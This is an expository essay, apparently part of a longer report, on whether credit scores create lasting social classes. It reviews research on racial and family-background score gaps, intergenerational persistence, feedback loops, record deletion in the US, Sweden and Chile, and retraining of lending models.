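A statistical bracket is any group that someone can mark off on a scale, such as people with scores between 550 and 600. Such a bracket begins to look like a class if it passes four tests:

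- **The position lasts.** People who hold it at one age mostly hold it years later.
- **Parents pass it on.** Children tend to end up near their parents' position.
- **It counts in several markets.** The same position affects borrowing, housing, work or insurance.
- **It reinforces itself.** Being in a low position makes it harder to leave.

The tests for lasting positions and inheritance restate Weber's point about movement between positions. The tests for use in several markets and self-reinforcement come from Fourcade and Healy's argument. A score bracket that passes only some of these tests may not be a class. Height, for example, lasts through adult life and passes from parents to children, but tall people are not a social class. Evidence on duration and inheritance can therefore rule out the claim that people with low credit scores form a class, but it can't establish the claim without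 evidence on the other two tests.

### How far apart the groups are

Researchers long lacked data for these tests because credit reports do not record race or parents' income. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) links credit bureau records to census and tax records for over 25 million people. One sample is a random 1 percent of people with Social Security numbers. Another links people born between 1978 and 1985 to their parents. The credit data cover every fourth year from 2004 to 2020 and include VantageScore 4.0, which predicts delinquencies of 90 days or more.

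By age 30, about 91 percent of people in these data had a credit report, including 94 percent of Black people and 93 percent of people from the poorest fifth of families. Black and White 30-year-olds also had similar numbers of accounts, about 10 and 11. The samples leave out people without Social Security numbers and people the Census Bureau could not match, so they probably miss some of the most marginal residents. Even so, lack of a credit report can't explain much of the difference between these groups.

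Their scores were much further apart.

| Group | Average score in 2020 | Had a 90-day delinquency by age 30 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 719 | 36% |
| Black | 621 | 73% |
| Hispanic | 670 | 50% |
| Asian | 746 | 20% |
| Parents in bottom fifth of incomes | 630 | 62% |
| Parents in top fifth of incomes | 740 | 20% |

American Indians and Alaska Natives averaged 641. The delinquency figures cover the four years before age 30. Men and women had nearly identical scores, although their incomes differ considerably.

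Lenders usually call scores of 600 or below subprime and scores above 660 prime. The median Black score was 604, just above the subprime range, and the median White score was 743. Even at the same level of parental income, Black people scored about 75 points lower on average than White people. Black people whose parents were at the 90th percentile of income had about the same average score as White people whose parents were at the 25th.

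Where people grew up also mattered. Among White people from families at the 25th percentile of income, those who grew up in Brooklyn had an average credit score of 719, compared with 629 for those from Indianapolis.

But these groups overlap a great deal. More than a third of White people had a serious delinquency by 30, and more than a quarter of Black people did not. Low scorers come disproportionately from groups that were already disadvantaged, but knowing a person's race or family income is not enough to know their score. This gives some support to Fourcade and Healy's claim that scores do not simply copy existing groups.

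### Whether the position lasts

In 2020, the gap between average Black and White credit scores was 95 points at age 25, 97 at age 30 and 92 at age 60. These figures don't follow the same people through life, so differences between generations could make them misleading. But the gap at age 40 was 91 points in 2004 and 94 in 2020, so generational change probably isn't hiding a strong tendency for the gap to close as people age.

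A gap between groups could last even if individuals' scores moved a lot, so Bakker and colleagues sorted people aged 23 to 30 into fifths by their 2008 scores and followed them. The second and fourth fifths started 134 points apart and were still 122 points apart in 2020, more than enough to separate a subprime borrower from a prime one.

Scores would have moved somewhat back toward the average even if nobody's underlying situation had changed, because anyone who had an unusually bad year in 2008 would tend to score better later. But the gap shrank by only about 9 percent in twelve years, so the 2008 scores must mostly have reflected something more durable than one bad year.

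These averages, however, hide people who rose or fell within each group. *Credit Scores and Inequality across the Life Cycle* (Chatterjee, Corbae and colleagues, 2025) also reports that scores spread out as people age. Because of this wider spread, 122 points makes less difference to a person's rank than it would have in 2008. The evidence supports the conclusion that most people kept their position, but it does not show that almost everyone did.

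### Whether parents pass it on

In the Chicago Fed's *How Similar Are Credit Scores Across Generations?* (2019), Hartley, Mazumder and Rajan directly measured the inheritance of credit scores by linking 113,046 children, born between 1964 and 1988, to their parents in a large sample of credit records. They used scores only from age 30 onward and averaged them over time, which reduces the effect of a temporary setback.

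When two sets of parents had credit scores 100 points apart, their children's scores differed by about 44 points on average. When both generations were ranked from 1 to 100, a difference of 10 percentiles between parents went with a difference of about 4 percentiles between their children. Children whose parents were at the 25th percentile ended up, on average, at the 40th. Only 7 percent of children with parents in the bottom fifth reached the top fifth, compared with the 20 percent expected if parents' scores made no difference.

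Americans inherit credit standing about as strongly as they inherit income. In both cases, a gap of 10 percentiles between parents predicts a gap of about 4 between their children. This is substantial, but it leaves room for a good deal of movement. If two grandparents are 50 percentiles apart and each generation passes on about 40 percent of the difference, their children will be 20 percentiles apart on average, and their grandchildren 8. This calculation assumes that grandparents have no influence except through parents, which may not be true. It also assumes that both families tend toward the same average, so it is too optimistic for families in groups with different averages, such as Black and White families with equal incomes.

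The Chicago Fed study had no record of who a child's parents were, so it counted as a parent anyone 16 to 45 years older who shared the child's address when the child first appeared in the data. This method could include an aunt or a lodger and miss the parents of children who left home early. Bakker and colleagues used tax returns that claimed the child as a dependent, which are better evidence of a family link. Their study also found that a child's chance of delinquency varied with the parents' score, even after controlling for the income and wealth of both generations.

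Parents can pass on part of a score by adding a child to one of their credit cards as an authorized user, which puts the card on the child's credit report. Black and Hispanic young people are half as likely as White young people to have such an account. But these accounts explain at most about 12 percent of the Black-White gap in scores and 19 percent of the gap by parental income, so most of the inheritance must happen in some other way.

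### Phone bills, income and hometowns

Late payments account for most of the Black-White gap in credit scores and most of the gap by parental income. Bakker and colleagues first adjusted the Black sample to match the White sample in authorized-user accounts and in the age and type of people's first accounts. Matching the samples on late payments as well explained a further 65 percent of the gap. The corresponding figure for the gap by parental income was 66 percent.

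Many of these late payments did not involve loans. More than 36 percent of Black 30-year-olds had recent nonmedical debts in collection, mostly unpaid phone, television, electricity and gas bills. People with such debts owed about $984 on average. Medical debts came next, at 24 percent, followed by credit cards at 15 percent, student loans at 14 percent and car loans at 10 percent. VantageScore 4.0 no longer counts medical debts. The overdue sums are often modest, and many people run them up before they have borrowed much from a bank.

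Income could account for roughly 15 percent of the difference in delinquency between Black and White people. Bakker and colleagues compared young adults with different incomes and found that those one percentile higher in the income distribution were 0.35 percentage points less likely to have a delinquency. Black and White people differed by about 16 percentiles in income, which could account for about 5.5 points of the 37-point difference in delinquency.

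More detailed income histories raised this share to 19 percent. For about 7,200 people, the researchers also had survey data on wealth, and income and wealth together explained about a third of the Black-White difference. Overall, they estimate that income and wealth explain at most 10 to 35 percent of the gaps by race, parental income and hometown. Even among people whose incomes exceeded $300,000 every year from 2004 to 2008, an unusual group of young adults, the Black-White difference in delinquency was 37 percentage points.

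Bakker and colleagues treat these figures as upper limits because people with higher incomes tend to have other advantages, and the method attributes some of the effect of those advantages to income. That reasoning is sound if the data measure income and wealth well. But annual tax records can't show a month without pay, and surveys of wealth contain errors, so the true contribution of money could be larger. The gap was about as wide among people whose income barely changed from year to year, which makes unstable pay a less likely explanation. However, income in 2020 predicted delinquencies in 2004–2008 better than income in those years did, so a few years of earnings in a person's twenties may be a poor measure of their family's resources or their long-term prospects.

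The study of children who moved gives stronger evidence on causes. Bakker and colleagues compared children who made similar moves at different ages, because families that move to places with high repayment rates may differ from families that don't. Each additional year a child spent in a county where delinquency was 1 percentage point lower reduced the child's later delinquency by about 0.02 percentage points.

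Suppose one county's delinquency rate is 10 points lower than another's. A child who moves to the lower-rate county at birth will be about 5 points less likely to fall behind on debt as an adult, and one who moves at age 10 about 3 points less likely. Moves before birth or after about age 25 made no additional difference. The result was almost the same when the researchers compared siblings who moved together at different ages. They conclude that exposure during childhood explains about 52 percent of the differences between hometowns.

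Better-paid jobs in adulthood explain only about a tenth of this effect. The researchers considered financial knowledge, friends who could help with money, and habits that children learn from the people around them as explanations, but could not settle on one. Children who grew up where many people defaulted on car loans were later more likely to default on car loans in particular.

The hometown result complicates the idea that people deserve their scores. A score is calculated from a person's own payments, but those payments depend partly on where their parents chose, or could afford, to live.

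### Whether scores record class or make it

The findings on timing are the main objection to Fourcade and Healy's argument. The gaps are already wide at age 25, before most people have mortgages or have paid high interest for many years. They begin largely with phone and utility bills, whose terms don't depend much on the customer's score. Much of the difference between places comes from childhood. If family and neighborhood produce the delinquencies, the score may only record a class position that people already had.

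Bakker and colleagues measured how many people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650 had a serious delinquency in the next four years. The share was 61 percent for Black people, 52 percent for Hispanic people, 47 percent for White people and 39 percent for Asian people. It was 54 percent for people whose parents were in the bottom fifth of incomes and 43 percent for those whose parents were in the top fifth. The score is therefore not calibrated across these groups, and it understates the differences in repayment between them.

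VantageScore's developer had reported in 2022 that the score showed no such racial bias. It did not have people's race and used the racial makeup of their ZIP codes instead. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result with the same method and found that the use of ZIP codes was the main reason for the disagreement. (Blattner and Nelson found no miscalibration among mortgage applicants, but applicants have better credit than the general population.)

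The researchers estimate that a score reflecting all the information in a person's race would widen the Black-White gap from about 100 points to about 130. The law forbids lenders to use race in this way, but the estimate suggests that replacing scores with more accurate AI models could widen the gaps if the underlying differences in repayment stay the same. Bakker and colleagues conclude that delinquencies, rather than the scoring algorithm, drive the differences in access to credit.

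This conclusion explains where the gaps come from, but not what happens to people once they have a low score. A credit score can both record a disadvantage and add to it, much as a criminal conviction records an earlier offense but employers also use it to turn people away years later.

Two 22-year-olds with the same income and habits can end up with different credit scores. If one moves apartments and never receives a final phone bill, the phone company may send the debt to a collector. Late payments can stay on a credit report for seven years, so lenders may charge this person more at 27 for a bill missed at 22. The score is a cause of the higher price, though not of the missed payment. Under Weber's definition, this puts the person in a class situation if the higher price affects their life strongly enough.

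Bakker and colleagues' own data show that a low score has consequences. Groups with lower scores had smaller loan balances even though they applied for credit more often, and they used payday lenders and pawnshops more. A score also affects people who have done nothing wrong. *Why do some people pay loans on time?* (Horwich, 2026) describes the team's comparison of people who had no delinquencies before or after they were scored. At age 25, Black people in this group scored more than 30 points lower than White people. VantageScore doesn't use race, so the difference must come from entries in their credit reports other than delinquencies. A lender that relied on the score would have overestimated these borrowers' risk.

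The score is too high for Black borrowers as a group and too low for those who always pay, and these two errors are compatible. Horwich cites a mathematical result by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg showing that no risk score can remove both while delinquency rates differ between the groups.

So the objection refutes the strong claim that scoring creates the classes it measures, but not the weaker claim that families and places largely determine who starts with a low score and the score then helps keep them there. The evidence on duration is compatible with the weaker claim, but also with a simpler explanation, that people kept similar scores from 2008 to 2020 because their habits and circumstances stayed the same, and the score itself contributed very little.

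One result favors the simpler explanation. Bakker and colleagues cite a trial in which people received $1,000 a month for three years, with no significant effect on their delinquencies. If that much extra money makes little difference to repayment, a somewhat higher interest rate may not make much difference either. But a bad credit report can also keep someone from getting an apartment or a job, and giving people cash does not test those effects. To find out how much a low score holds people back, researchers need to compare similar people whose credit reports differ for reasons unrelated to their own conduct.

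## How a score can help cause what it predicts

American credit bureaus remove most negative entries after seven years and Swedish bureaus after three, and governments occasionally order bureaus to erase records early. Removing an entry changes a person's credit report overnight without changing the person, so researchers have used the timing of these removals to measure how a bad record affects borrowing and employment.

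Their results help show how strong the feedback loops in credit scoring are. In a feedback loop, a decision based on a prediction changes the predicted outcome or the data used for the next prediction. At least four such loops could operate in credit.

### Four loops

The price loop starts when a lender expects a borrower to default and charges more, and the higher payments then make default more likely. In the earlier example of risk-based pricing, the riskier existing customers paid 16.7 percent interest instead of 11.7 percent, or an extra $500 on a one-year loan of $10,000. Many borrowers could absorb that, but someone with no savings might fall behind because of it.

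An employer who sees a bad credit report may turn the applicant away. The applicant then earns less and leaves more bills unpaid, which makes the report worse.

Unlike these two loops, which change what people do, the other two change only what lenders know. In the thin-file loop, a person whom lenders refuse builds no payment record, so the next score is imprecise and lenders refuse again. In the selection loop, a lender retrains its model on its own past loans, which show only how accepted applicants behaved. If the model is wrong about a type of applicant that the lender always refuses, the lender can't discover the mistake from its own data.

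Lower loan prices could weaken the price loop, and limits on employers' credit checks could weaken the job loop. The thin-file and selection loops instead need information about people whom lenders now turn away.

### A flag that predicts only what it causes

A small model shows how large an effect a feedback loop can have by itself. Suppose everyone in a population has the same 10 percent chance of defaulting in any period. A default adds a flag to the person's credit report. While flagged, the person pays more for credit, and their chance of default rises by *d*, here 30 percentage points. The flag clears after one period without a default.

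Accuracy alone can't show whether a score measures existing risk or creates it. In this population, flagged people default 40 percent of the time and unflagged people 10 percent, so a lender would find the flag very useful, and a regulator who compared the predictions with the outcomes would find them perfectly accurate. Yet nobody in the population is inherently riskier than anyone else, and without flags everyone would default 10 percent of the time.

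The table compares the default risk of a person who starts with a flag and a person who starts without one.

| Period | Starts with a flag | Starts without a flag | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| 2 | 22% | 13% | 9 points |
| 3 | 16.6% | 13.9% | 2.7 points |

In period 2, the first person has a 40 percent chance of carrying a flag and the second has a 10 percent chance. Their risks are therefore 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 22 percent and 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 13 percent. Each further period multiplies the difference by *d*, so the first person's excess risk in period *k* is *d* to the power *k*. Both people's risk approaches 14.3 percent, which is 10 percent divided by 1 − *d*. The flags leave everyone somewhat worse off permanently, but they do not split the population into two lasting groups.

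A weak loop like this one fades, so it can help create lasting classes only if something else is present. One possibility is a long record. The next table shows how many periods a flag lasts on average when it clears after one clean period and when it clears only after seven in a row.

| Extra default risk from the flag | One clean period needed | Seven clean periods needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 10.9 |
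| 3 points | 1.1 | 12.7 |
| 30 points | 1.7 | 86.8 |

If a flag adds 30 percentage points of risk and stays on the record until a person has had seven clean periods in a row, a flagged person has less than a 3 percent chance of getting through the next seven periods cleanly. If a period is a year, the average flag lasts longer than most people live. Real credit reports are less severe because old entries usually count for less than recent ones. And if a flag adds only 3 percentage points of risk, the added risk lengthens its average duration from 10.9 periods to 12.7.

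Linked markets can also keep a loop going. If the flag adds 20 points of risk through the price of credit alone, the excess in period 3 is only 0.8 points. If landlords and employers also react to the flag and each add 20 points, *d* triples to 60 points and the excess in period 3 is 21.6 points, 27 times as large.

Finally, people may differ in underlying risk from the start. If one group's risk is 10 percent and another's is 20 percent, and *d* is 30 points, their default rates settle at 14.3 and 28.6 percent. The loop widens the gap from 10 points to about 14, and the wider gap does not fade. Of the three cases, this one best fits the differences by race and family background, which are already wide by age 25.

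### When a bankruptcy flag comes off

Bankruptcy offers one way to estimate how large *d* is in practice. Most American households that go bankrupt use one of two chapters of the bankruptcy code. Under Chapter 7, they give up any assets the law doesn't protect, and the court cancels most debts not secured by a house or car. Under Chapter 13, they keep most of their assets and repay part of their debts over three to five years. Credit bureaus remove a Chapter 13 flag seven years after the filing and a Chapter 7 flag after ten.

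*Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2020) compared the two groups around the seventh year, when only the Chapter 13 filers lost their flags. It used credit bureau records for about 300,000 people and tax records for about 3.5 million. On most measures the groups had moved in parallel until then, so it is reasonable to attribute a sudden difference to the flag.

Credit scores rose by about 9 points from an average of 594, and borrowing rose substantially. Three years after the removal, credit card limits were $1,328 higher than they would otherwise have been, and card balances were $781 higher. The average limit before the removal was $2,784. The share of people with a mortgage rose by 2 percentage points in the first year. This effect came from 2008 to 2011, when mortgage lenders had become strict.

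Employment and earnings barely changed. Dobbie and colleagues could rule out an employment gain of more than 0.4 percentage points after three years, or an earnings gain of more than 0.4 percent. The effects were similarly small for minority workers and for people who lost their flags just after the financial crisis. They found some signs of faster hiring among people without jobs, but these depended heavily on the statistical method.

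To explain the contrast, the researchers looked at people whose bankruptcy flags had recently disappeared. New lenders and employers could no longer see the bankruptcy, but the researchers could. Among people with similar past scores who had never filed, 19.3 percent missed card payments over the next three years. The rate was 5.2 percentage points higher among those whose flags had disappeared. But their chance of still being in the same job three years later differed from that of comparable workers by less than a percentage point, so an employer who ignored the flag would have lost very little.

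This test also shows that real bankruptcy filers remained riskier than their new scores implied after their flags were removed, whereas a person in the model becomes as safe as anyone else as soon as the flag disappears. Part of the filers' extra risk may have come from their years with the flag and from the extra borrowing after its removal. But the result is hard to explain unless bankruptcy is also a sign of something lasting about people's finances.

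The scores are a hint that the price loop caused few of these people's defaults. If expensive credit had been causing many of them, removing the flag should have started a lasting improvement in scores. Instead, the gain shrank from about 9 points in the first year to about 2 in the third. This is not a clean test, because larger card balances can also lower a score and the bureau data contain no interest rates.

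Dobbie, Keys and Mahoney (2017), in *Credit Market Consequences of Credit Flag Removals*, studied 246,000 people who had a bankruptcy flag or a charge-off (a debt the lender has written off as a loss) removed from their credit reports. Scores rose by 14 or 15 points in the first year, and in most of their estimates people took out more new card credit. After bankruptcy flags were removed, the gain lasted at least three years. But this part of the study compared people before and after a removal, without a group that kept its flags, so it is weaker evidence about later years.

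### A shorter record in Sweden

A Swedish study reached a very different conclusion about jobs. Swedish law allows a missed payment to stay on a credit report for three years. Until October 2003, the bureaus deleted these entries only once a year, on December 31. Then a computer upgrade let them delete each entry exactly three years after it appeared. Someone who defaulted in February 2000 had the record until October 2003, or three years and eight months, while someone who defaulted in February 2001 had it for three years.

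Bos, Breza and Liberman (2016), in *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, compared people who had defaulted early in one of those two years with people who had defaulted early in the other. To allow for other differences between the years, they made the same comparison for people who had defaulted late in each year, for whom the new rule changed little. None of these people could have timed their defaults to benefit, because the government announced the change only in 2003.

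The study's 15,232 people came from a list of nearly everyone in Sweden who took out a pawn loan between 1999 and 2012. Only 43 percent of them had been in work for the whole year, on average, before their records cleared. Having the record deleted about five and a half months sooner raised that share by 2.8 percentage points in the year of the deletion. People whose records were deleted sooner also earned more, relied less on self-employment and were more likely to move.

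The published version, *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* (2018), estimates that an additional year of negative information reduces employment by 3 percentage points and wage earnings by $1,000. The draft's similar employment estimate was for less than half a year of extra information. The two versions therefore imply different effects per month, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

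In the draft, Bos and colleagues also tried to establish whether people found work because employers saw a clean report or because new loans helped them get a job. Swedish lenders can see how many missed payments a person has on record, but employers see only whether there are any. When their records cleared, people with many missed payments got more credit and people with few did not, yet employment rose by similar amounts in both groups. If credit had led to the jobs, employment should have risen mainly among the people who got more of it. Bos and colleagues conclude that employers' screening was probably the main cause. One or two missed payments therefore hurt a person's job prospects about as much as many did.

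### Why the two countries might differ

Dobbie and colleagues suggest that a bad credit record is a much worse sign in Sweden because it is rarer there. In a 2008 survey, fewer than 1 percent of Swedish households were behind on a mortgage, and fewer than 1 percent were behind on another loan. In a 2007 American survey, 20.8 percent of households had been late on debt payments. The surveys may have counted late payments differently, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. An employer who rejected everyone with a blemish would lose a large part of the workforce in America but very few applicants in Sweden.

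The Swedish entries were also newer when they disappeared, at three to four years old, compared with seven for the American ones. By the seventh year, an American who was going to lose a job over a bankruptcy had probably already lost it, and deleting the flag could not undo that. Dobbie and colleagues acknowledge that their results are less informative about recent entries, or about other kinds of negative entry that employers may take more seriously.

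The two groups also differed in their ties to work. The Swedish pawn borrowers were only weakly attached to the job market, so one more obstacle could easily keep them out of work. About 87.5 percent of the American Chapter 13 filers already had wages from a job before their flags came off, and a clean report helps people less when they aren't applying for work.

These explanations are compatible, and the studies can't show how much each contributes. Together, the studies suggest that the job loop occurs in some settings but depends on how employers interpret a record, how old the record is and whose it is.

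Even the Swedish effect may not create a strong loop, because a loop's strength is found by multiplying the effects at each step. Suppose a bad record causes 3 people in 100 to lose their jobs, and losing a job raises a person's chance of default by 30 percentage points. The record then raises the whole group's default rate by 0.03 × 30 = 0.9 percentage points through this route. In the model, an effect of that size disappears almost at once. But although the average effect is small, the three people who lose their jobs suffer a heavy loss, and long unemployment can harm their prospects long after the record is gone.

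### Deleting the records of a fifth of a country

If bad records hold people back, governments could order bureaus to delete more of them. Chile tried this in February 2012, when a law forced credit bureaus to stop reporting existing defaults for anyone whose defaults totaled less than 2.5 million pesos, or about $5,000. The law cleared the records of about 2.8 million people, 21 percent of Chilean adults. It applied only once, and bureaus continued to record new defaults.

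*The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (Liberman, Neilson and colleagues, 2019) found that borrowing by people with defaults rose 46 percent relative to borrowing by people without them. This figure can't show whether total lending increased, because it combines gains for one group with losses for the other.

To separate the two, the researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict bank defaults, first with the deleted records and then without them. Predicted risk rose for 61 percent of borrowers when the records were left out. Most of these people had no defaults on record, but the model could no longer distinguish them from people who did. The researchers then compared borrowing by people whose predicted risk rose, and by those whose risk fell, with borrowing by people whose risk stayed the same.

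| Change in predicted risk after the deletion | Change in borrowing |
|---|---|
| Rose | −6.4% |
| Fell | +11.8% |
| Both groups together | −3.5% |

The borrowers who lost most were poorer people with small loans, who closely resembled the main beneficiaries but had not defaulted. The median interest rate on small loans also rose by about 5 percentage points, from about 26 percent, while rates on large loans did not change.

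Within three years, the number of Chileans with a recorded default had almost returned to its old level. This could have happened even if the records had caused many of the defaults, as the worked model shows. Wiping out every flag in the model cuts the default rate from 14.3 to 10 percent for one period. The rate rises to 13 percent in the next period and 13.9 percent in the one after, because new defaults still create new flags. A single deletion has only a temporary effect whether people's circumstances or their records cause the defaults.

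In a smaller purge in 2017, public records other than bankruptcies disappeared from credit reports in the United States. According to *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, people whose records were removed were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card a year later. Their card limits and card debt each rose by 6 percent. Among people who had never had a public record, credit shifted away from those in parts of the market where such records had been common. As in Chile, lenders that lost information about individuals seem to have relied more on what they knew about similar people.

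Deleting bad records can therefore weaken the feedback loop for the people who have them, but it does some harm to people with good records and similar finances. Whether deletion is worthwhile depends partly on benefits outside the credit market, such as the employment gains in Sweden. The Chilean study did not measure such benefits.

### Files that stay thin

Deletion makes a score less precise for everyone whose records look alike, but some groups' scores are imprecise even without it. Blattner and Nelson measured this imprecision by linking TransUnion's credit reports for 50 million people to data on their homes, mortgages and social backgrounds. Lenders can't observe whether a rejected mortgage applicant would have repaid, so the researchers looked at how rejected applicants paid their other debts, such as car loans.

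One study measured accuracy by the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a worse score than a randomly chosen person who repaid. A score that ranked people at random would get this right half the time. On this measure, a widely used credit score was 7 to 9 percent less accurate for minority and low-income mortgage applicants than for others.

Blattner and Nelson found that short histories, few loans, little variety and past defaults in credit files explained about half of the difference in accuracy between groups. They also tested whether a poor formula was the cause, perhaps one that fits the majority and ignores patterns specific to smaller groups. They built separate models for each group, gave minority applicants more weight, and trained advanced machine-learning models on hundreds of items from each credit report. None of these changes narrowed the difference much, which suggests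 that the formula mattered less than the contents of the files.

The researchers then simulated a mortgage market in which scores were equally precise for every group. The gaps in approval rates shrank by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants went to good risks whom lenders had refused for lack of information.

Blattner and Nelson point out that unequal access to credit at one time leads to unequal information later, and they call this persistence "credit score hysteresis." The person's actual risk need not change in this loop. Lenders can keep refusing an applicant who remains creditworthy, and there is no reason for the effect to fade as it does in the flag model. The loop ends when new information arrives from another source, such as rent payments or a lender willing to take a chance.

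The study provides strong evidence that thin files produce imprecise scores, but how often refusals keep files thin is less clear. Bakker and colleagues found that Black and White Americans have similar numbers of credit accounts by age 30, so the thin-file loop can explain only part of the difference in how lenders treat them. The loop probably matters most for recent immigrants and people who have mainly used lenders that don't report to the bureaus.

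### Lending more to people with low scores

Lenders could also try to interrupt these loops by approving more people from a disadvantaged group, but early work showed that this can backfire. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models a lender whose borrowers' scores rise if they repay and fall if they default.

Suppose repayment adds 50 points to a score and default subtracts 100. A loan then raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. Suppose also that the lender earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $400 on a default, so it breaks even when the chance of repayment is 80 percent. On average, loans to people between these two levels lose the lender money but raise the borrowers' scores, while loans to people below two-thirds lose money and also lower scores.

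A fairness rule can push a lender into either range. Liu and colleagues considered one rule that the lender must approve the same share of each group, and another that it must approve the same share of those in each group who would repay. Under either rule, the disadvantaged group's average score could rise, stay the same or fall. The rules were less likely to do harm if the lender had been underestimating the group's ability to repay. The model covered a single round of lending and assumed that a refusal had no effect on the applicant's score.

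*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses this model to examine how the lender does in the next round. For example, an applicant with a 79 percent chance of repaying is just below the break-even point, and the lender expects to lose $5 on the loan. But if an applicant who repays is 85 percent likely to repay the next loan, that second loan has an expected profit of $25. The 79 percent chance of reaching it is worth about $20 today, which more than covers the expected loss on the first loan.

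Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, under conditions of this kind, a lender that gives little or no weight to fairness does worse than it could. Once borrowers have responded, some fairer policy would leave the lender at least as well off and the disadvantaged group no worse off. The result is easier to obtain when the policy raises the disadvantaged group's approval rate without lowering the other group's. If the policy narrows the gap partly by refusing more people from the advantaged group, the gains in the disadvantaged group have to outweigh the losses in the advantaged group.

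They also found that a lender that judges its model by accuracy rather than profit can appear to benefit when borrowers default, because people with ruined scores are easier to classify correctly. Improved accuracy after deployment is therefore not evidence that borrowers are better off.

The weak point of this work is its assumption that a higher score goes with a better chance of repaying, whatever raised the score. Repaying a loan might teach someone to manage debt, or it might only add a good entry to their credit file. The model also leaves out a practical obstacle. Credit bureaus share repayment records, so a competitor can offer the second loan and collect the profit after the first lender has taken the risk.

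### Models that retrain on their own decisions

Scoring companies used to rebuild their models every few years. Companies can retrain machine-learning models far more often, and each new version then learns from data that earlier versions helped to shape. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues supplied the basic theory in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. A model is performatively stable if it best fits the data that result from its own use, so that retraining gives no reason to change it. They also worked out when repeated retraining leads to a stable model. In essence, this requires people to respond weakly enough to the model's predictions.

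Stability is a weak standard. In the flag example, a model that predicts 40 percent for flagged people and 10 percent for the rest is stable because each new round of data matches its predictions, even though the flag causes the entire difference.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that each outcome depends partly on a real characteristic of the person and partly on the model's current prediction. If the prediction has a weight of 0.3, each retraining keeps 30 percent of any initial error, so an error of 10 points shrinks to 3, then to 0.9. Real differences remain and are enlarged by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.3), as in the flag model. Hardt also proves that when the feedback is too strong for ordinary retraining to stabilize, penalizing extreme predictions can stabilize it, and the model still recovers the pattern of the real differences.

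This is fairly reassuring about AI systems that start with an arbitrary prejudice, because retraining can remove it. Hardt's more general version of the model, in which feedback is stronger for some people than for others, is less reassuring. Suppose two groups both have an underlying default risk of 10 percent, but the weight of the prediction is 0.3 for one and 0.6 for the other, perhaps because the second group has no savings to cover a higher payment. Their default rates settle at 14.3 and 25 percent, and the gap remains however often the model is retrained.

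Hardt's result also requires the company to keep observing outcomes for every type of person, but lenders do not observe outcomes for people they refuse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how badly this can go wrong, using an example that is easy to adapt to lending. Suppose 10 percent of applicants have long credit histories, 90 percent have short ones, and all of them would repay. The model has a single weight, zero or greater, that counts in favor of long histories and against short ones. If the lender could see everyone's outcomes, it would set the weight to zero and accept everyone.

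But suppose the weight starts slightly above zero. The lender accepts only people with long histories, and all of them repay. Retraining on these records links long histories to repayment and raises the weight to its maximum. The lender keeps refusing nine out of ten good customers, while its records show a perfect success rate. The missing data alone produce this error, since nobody has changed their behavior in response to the model. A realistic model has more than one weight and would usually do better, but it also lacks evidence about the people it excludes.

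Valdrighi and colleagues propose that a lender estimate a range for how likely refused applicants are to repay, based on similar applicants it accepted. The lender would then train its model to do well in the worst case within that range. They tested the method in a simulation based on FICO data, with 400 rounds of retraining. The resulting model stayed closer than the alternatives to one trained on everyone's outcomes. But to set the range, the lender has to know how much repayment can differ between similar applicants, and it can't learn this from accepted applicants alone. In one version of the test, the researchers estimated this difference from a small number of applicants accepted at random. A real lender that did the same would have to make some loans that its model would have rejected.

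A general-purpose AI model that screens résumés according to an employer's instructions does not automatically learn from the people the employer hires. The selection loop begins only if the employer or the developer uses the results to adjust the system. But without such results, nobody finds out about the model's mistakes.

Credit has a partial safeguard that hiring mostly lacks. An applicant whom one lender refuses can often borrow from another, and the credit bureau records how that loan turns out. Employers rarely find out how the people they rejected performed elsewhere. The safeguard in credit works only when lenders disagree about whom to refuse.

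## When many markets rely on one score or one model

In the United States, lenders, insurers, landlords and employers all buy information from the same credit bureaus, so one bad credit report can count against a person in all four markets. These businesses want to know different things, so they might otherwise disagree about whom to turn away. Someone who misses card payments may be a careful driver, and someone with an old bankruptcy may always pay the rent. Like the credit bureaus, AI vendors now serve many firms at once, by selling them a single model that screens people.

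### Credit scores in home and car insurance

Insurers looked at credit files long before scores existed, but credit history became a standard part of their pricing only after FICO introduced an insurance score in 1993. *Pricing Protection* (Blonz, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the practice was widespread by 2005. An insurance score is based on the same credit report as an ordinary credit score but predicts insurance claims instead of missed payments. According to NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, an insurance score may weight the items in the report differently, and insurers usually combine it with other information, such as past claims. The two kinds of score are still very highly correlated. NerdWallet's *Should Insurance Companies Be Able to Consider Your Credit History?* reports that 85 to 95 percent of insurers use insurance scores in most states.

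Blonz and colleagues used about 70 million insurance policies linked to mortgages to measure how much more homeowners with low credit scores pay. In 2024, the fifth of homeowners with the lowest scores, below about 671, paid about $550 (24 percent) more a year than the fifth with the highest scores for the same coverage in the same state.

Low scorers pay more for home insurance than high scorers, and the gap stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for each home's predicted losses from storms, wildfires and other disasters. Living in more dangerous places therefore does not explain the higher premiums. From 2015 to 2024, being in the most exposed fifth of homes rather than the safest fifth added about $360 to the annual premium, and having the worst credit rather than the best added about the same amount.

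*Penalized* (2025), a brief from the Consumer Federation of America, a campaign group, gives a much larger penalty of $1,996 a year, or 99 percent. That figure comes from insurers' quotes, whereas Blonz and colleagues used the premiums people paid. Homeowners with low scores may choose insurers that give credit less weight, so Blonz and colleagues' smaller figure is probably a better guide to what they spend. *Price signals and credit penalties in the home insurance market*, which also uses quotes, argues that a high premium for a house in a hurricane zone gives the owner a reason to reduce the risk, but improving a credit score does not protect the house.

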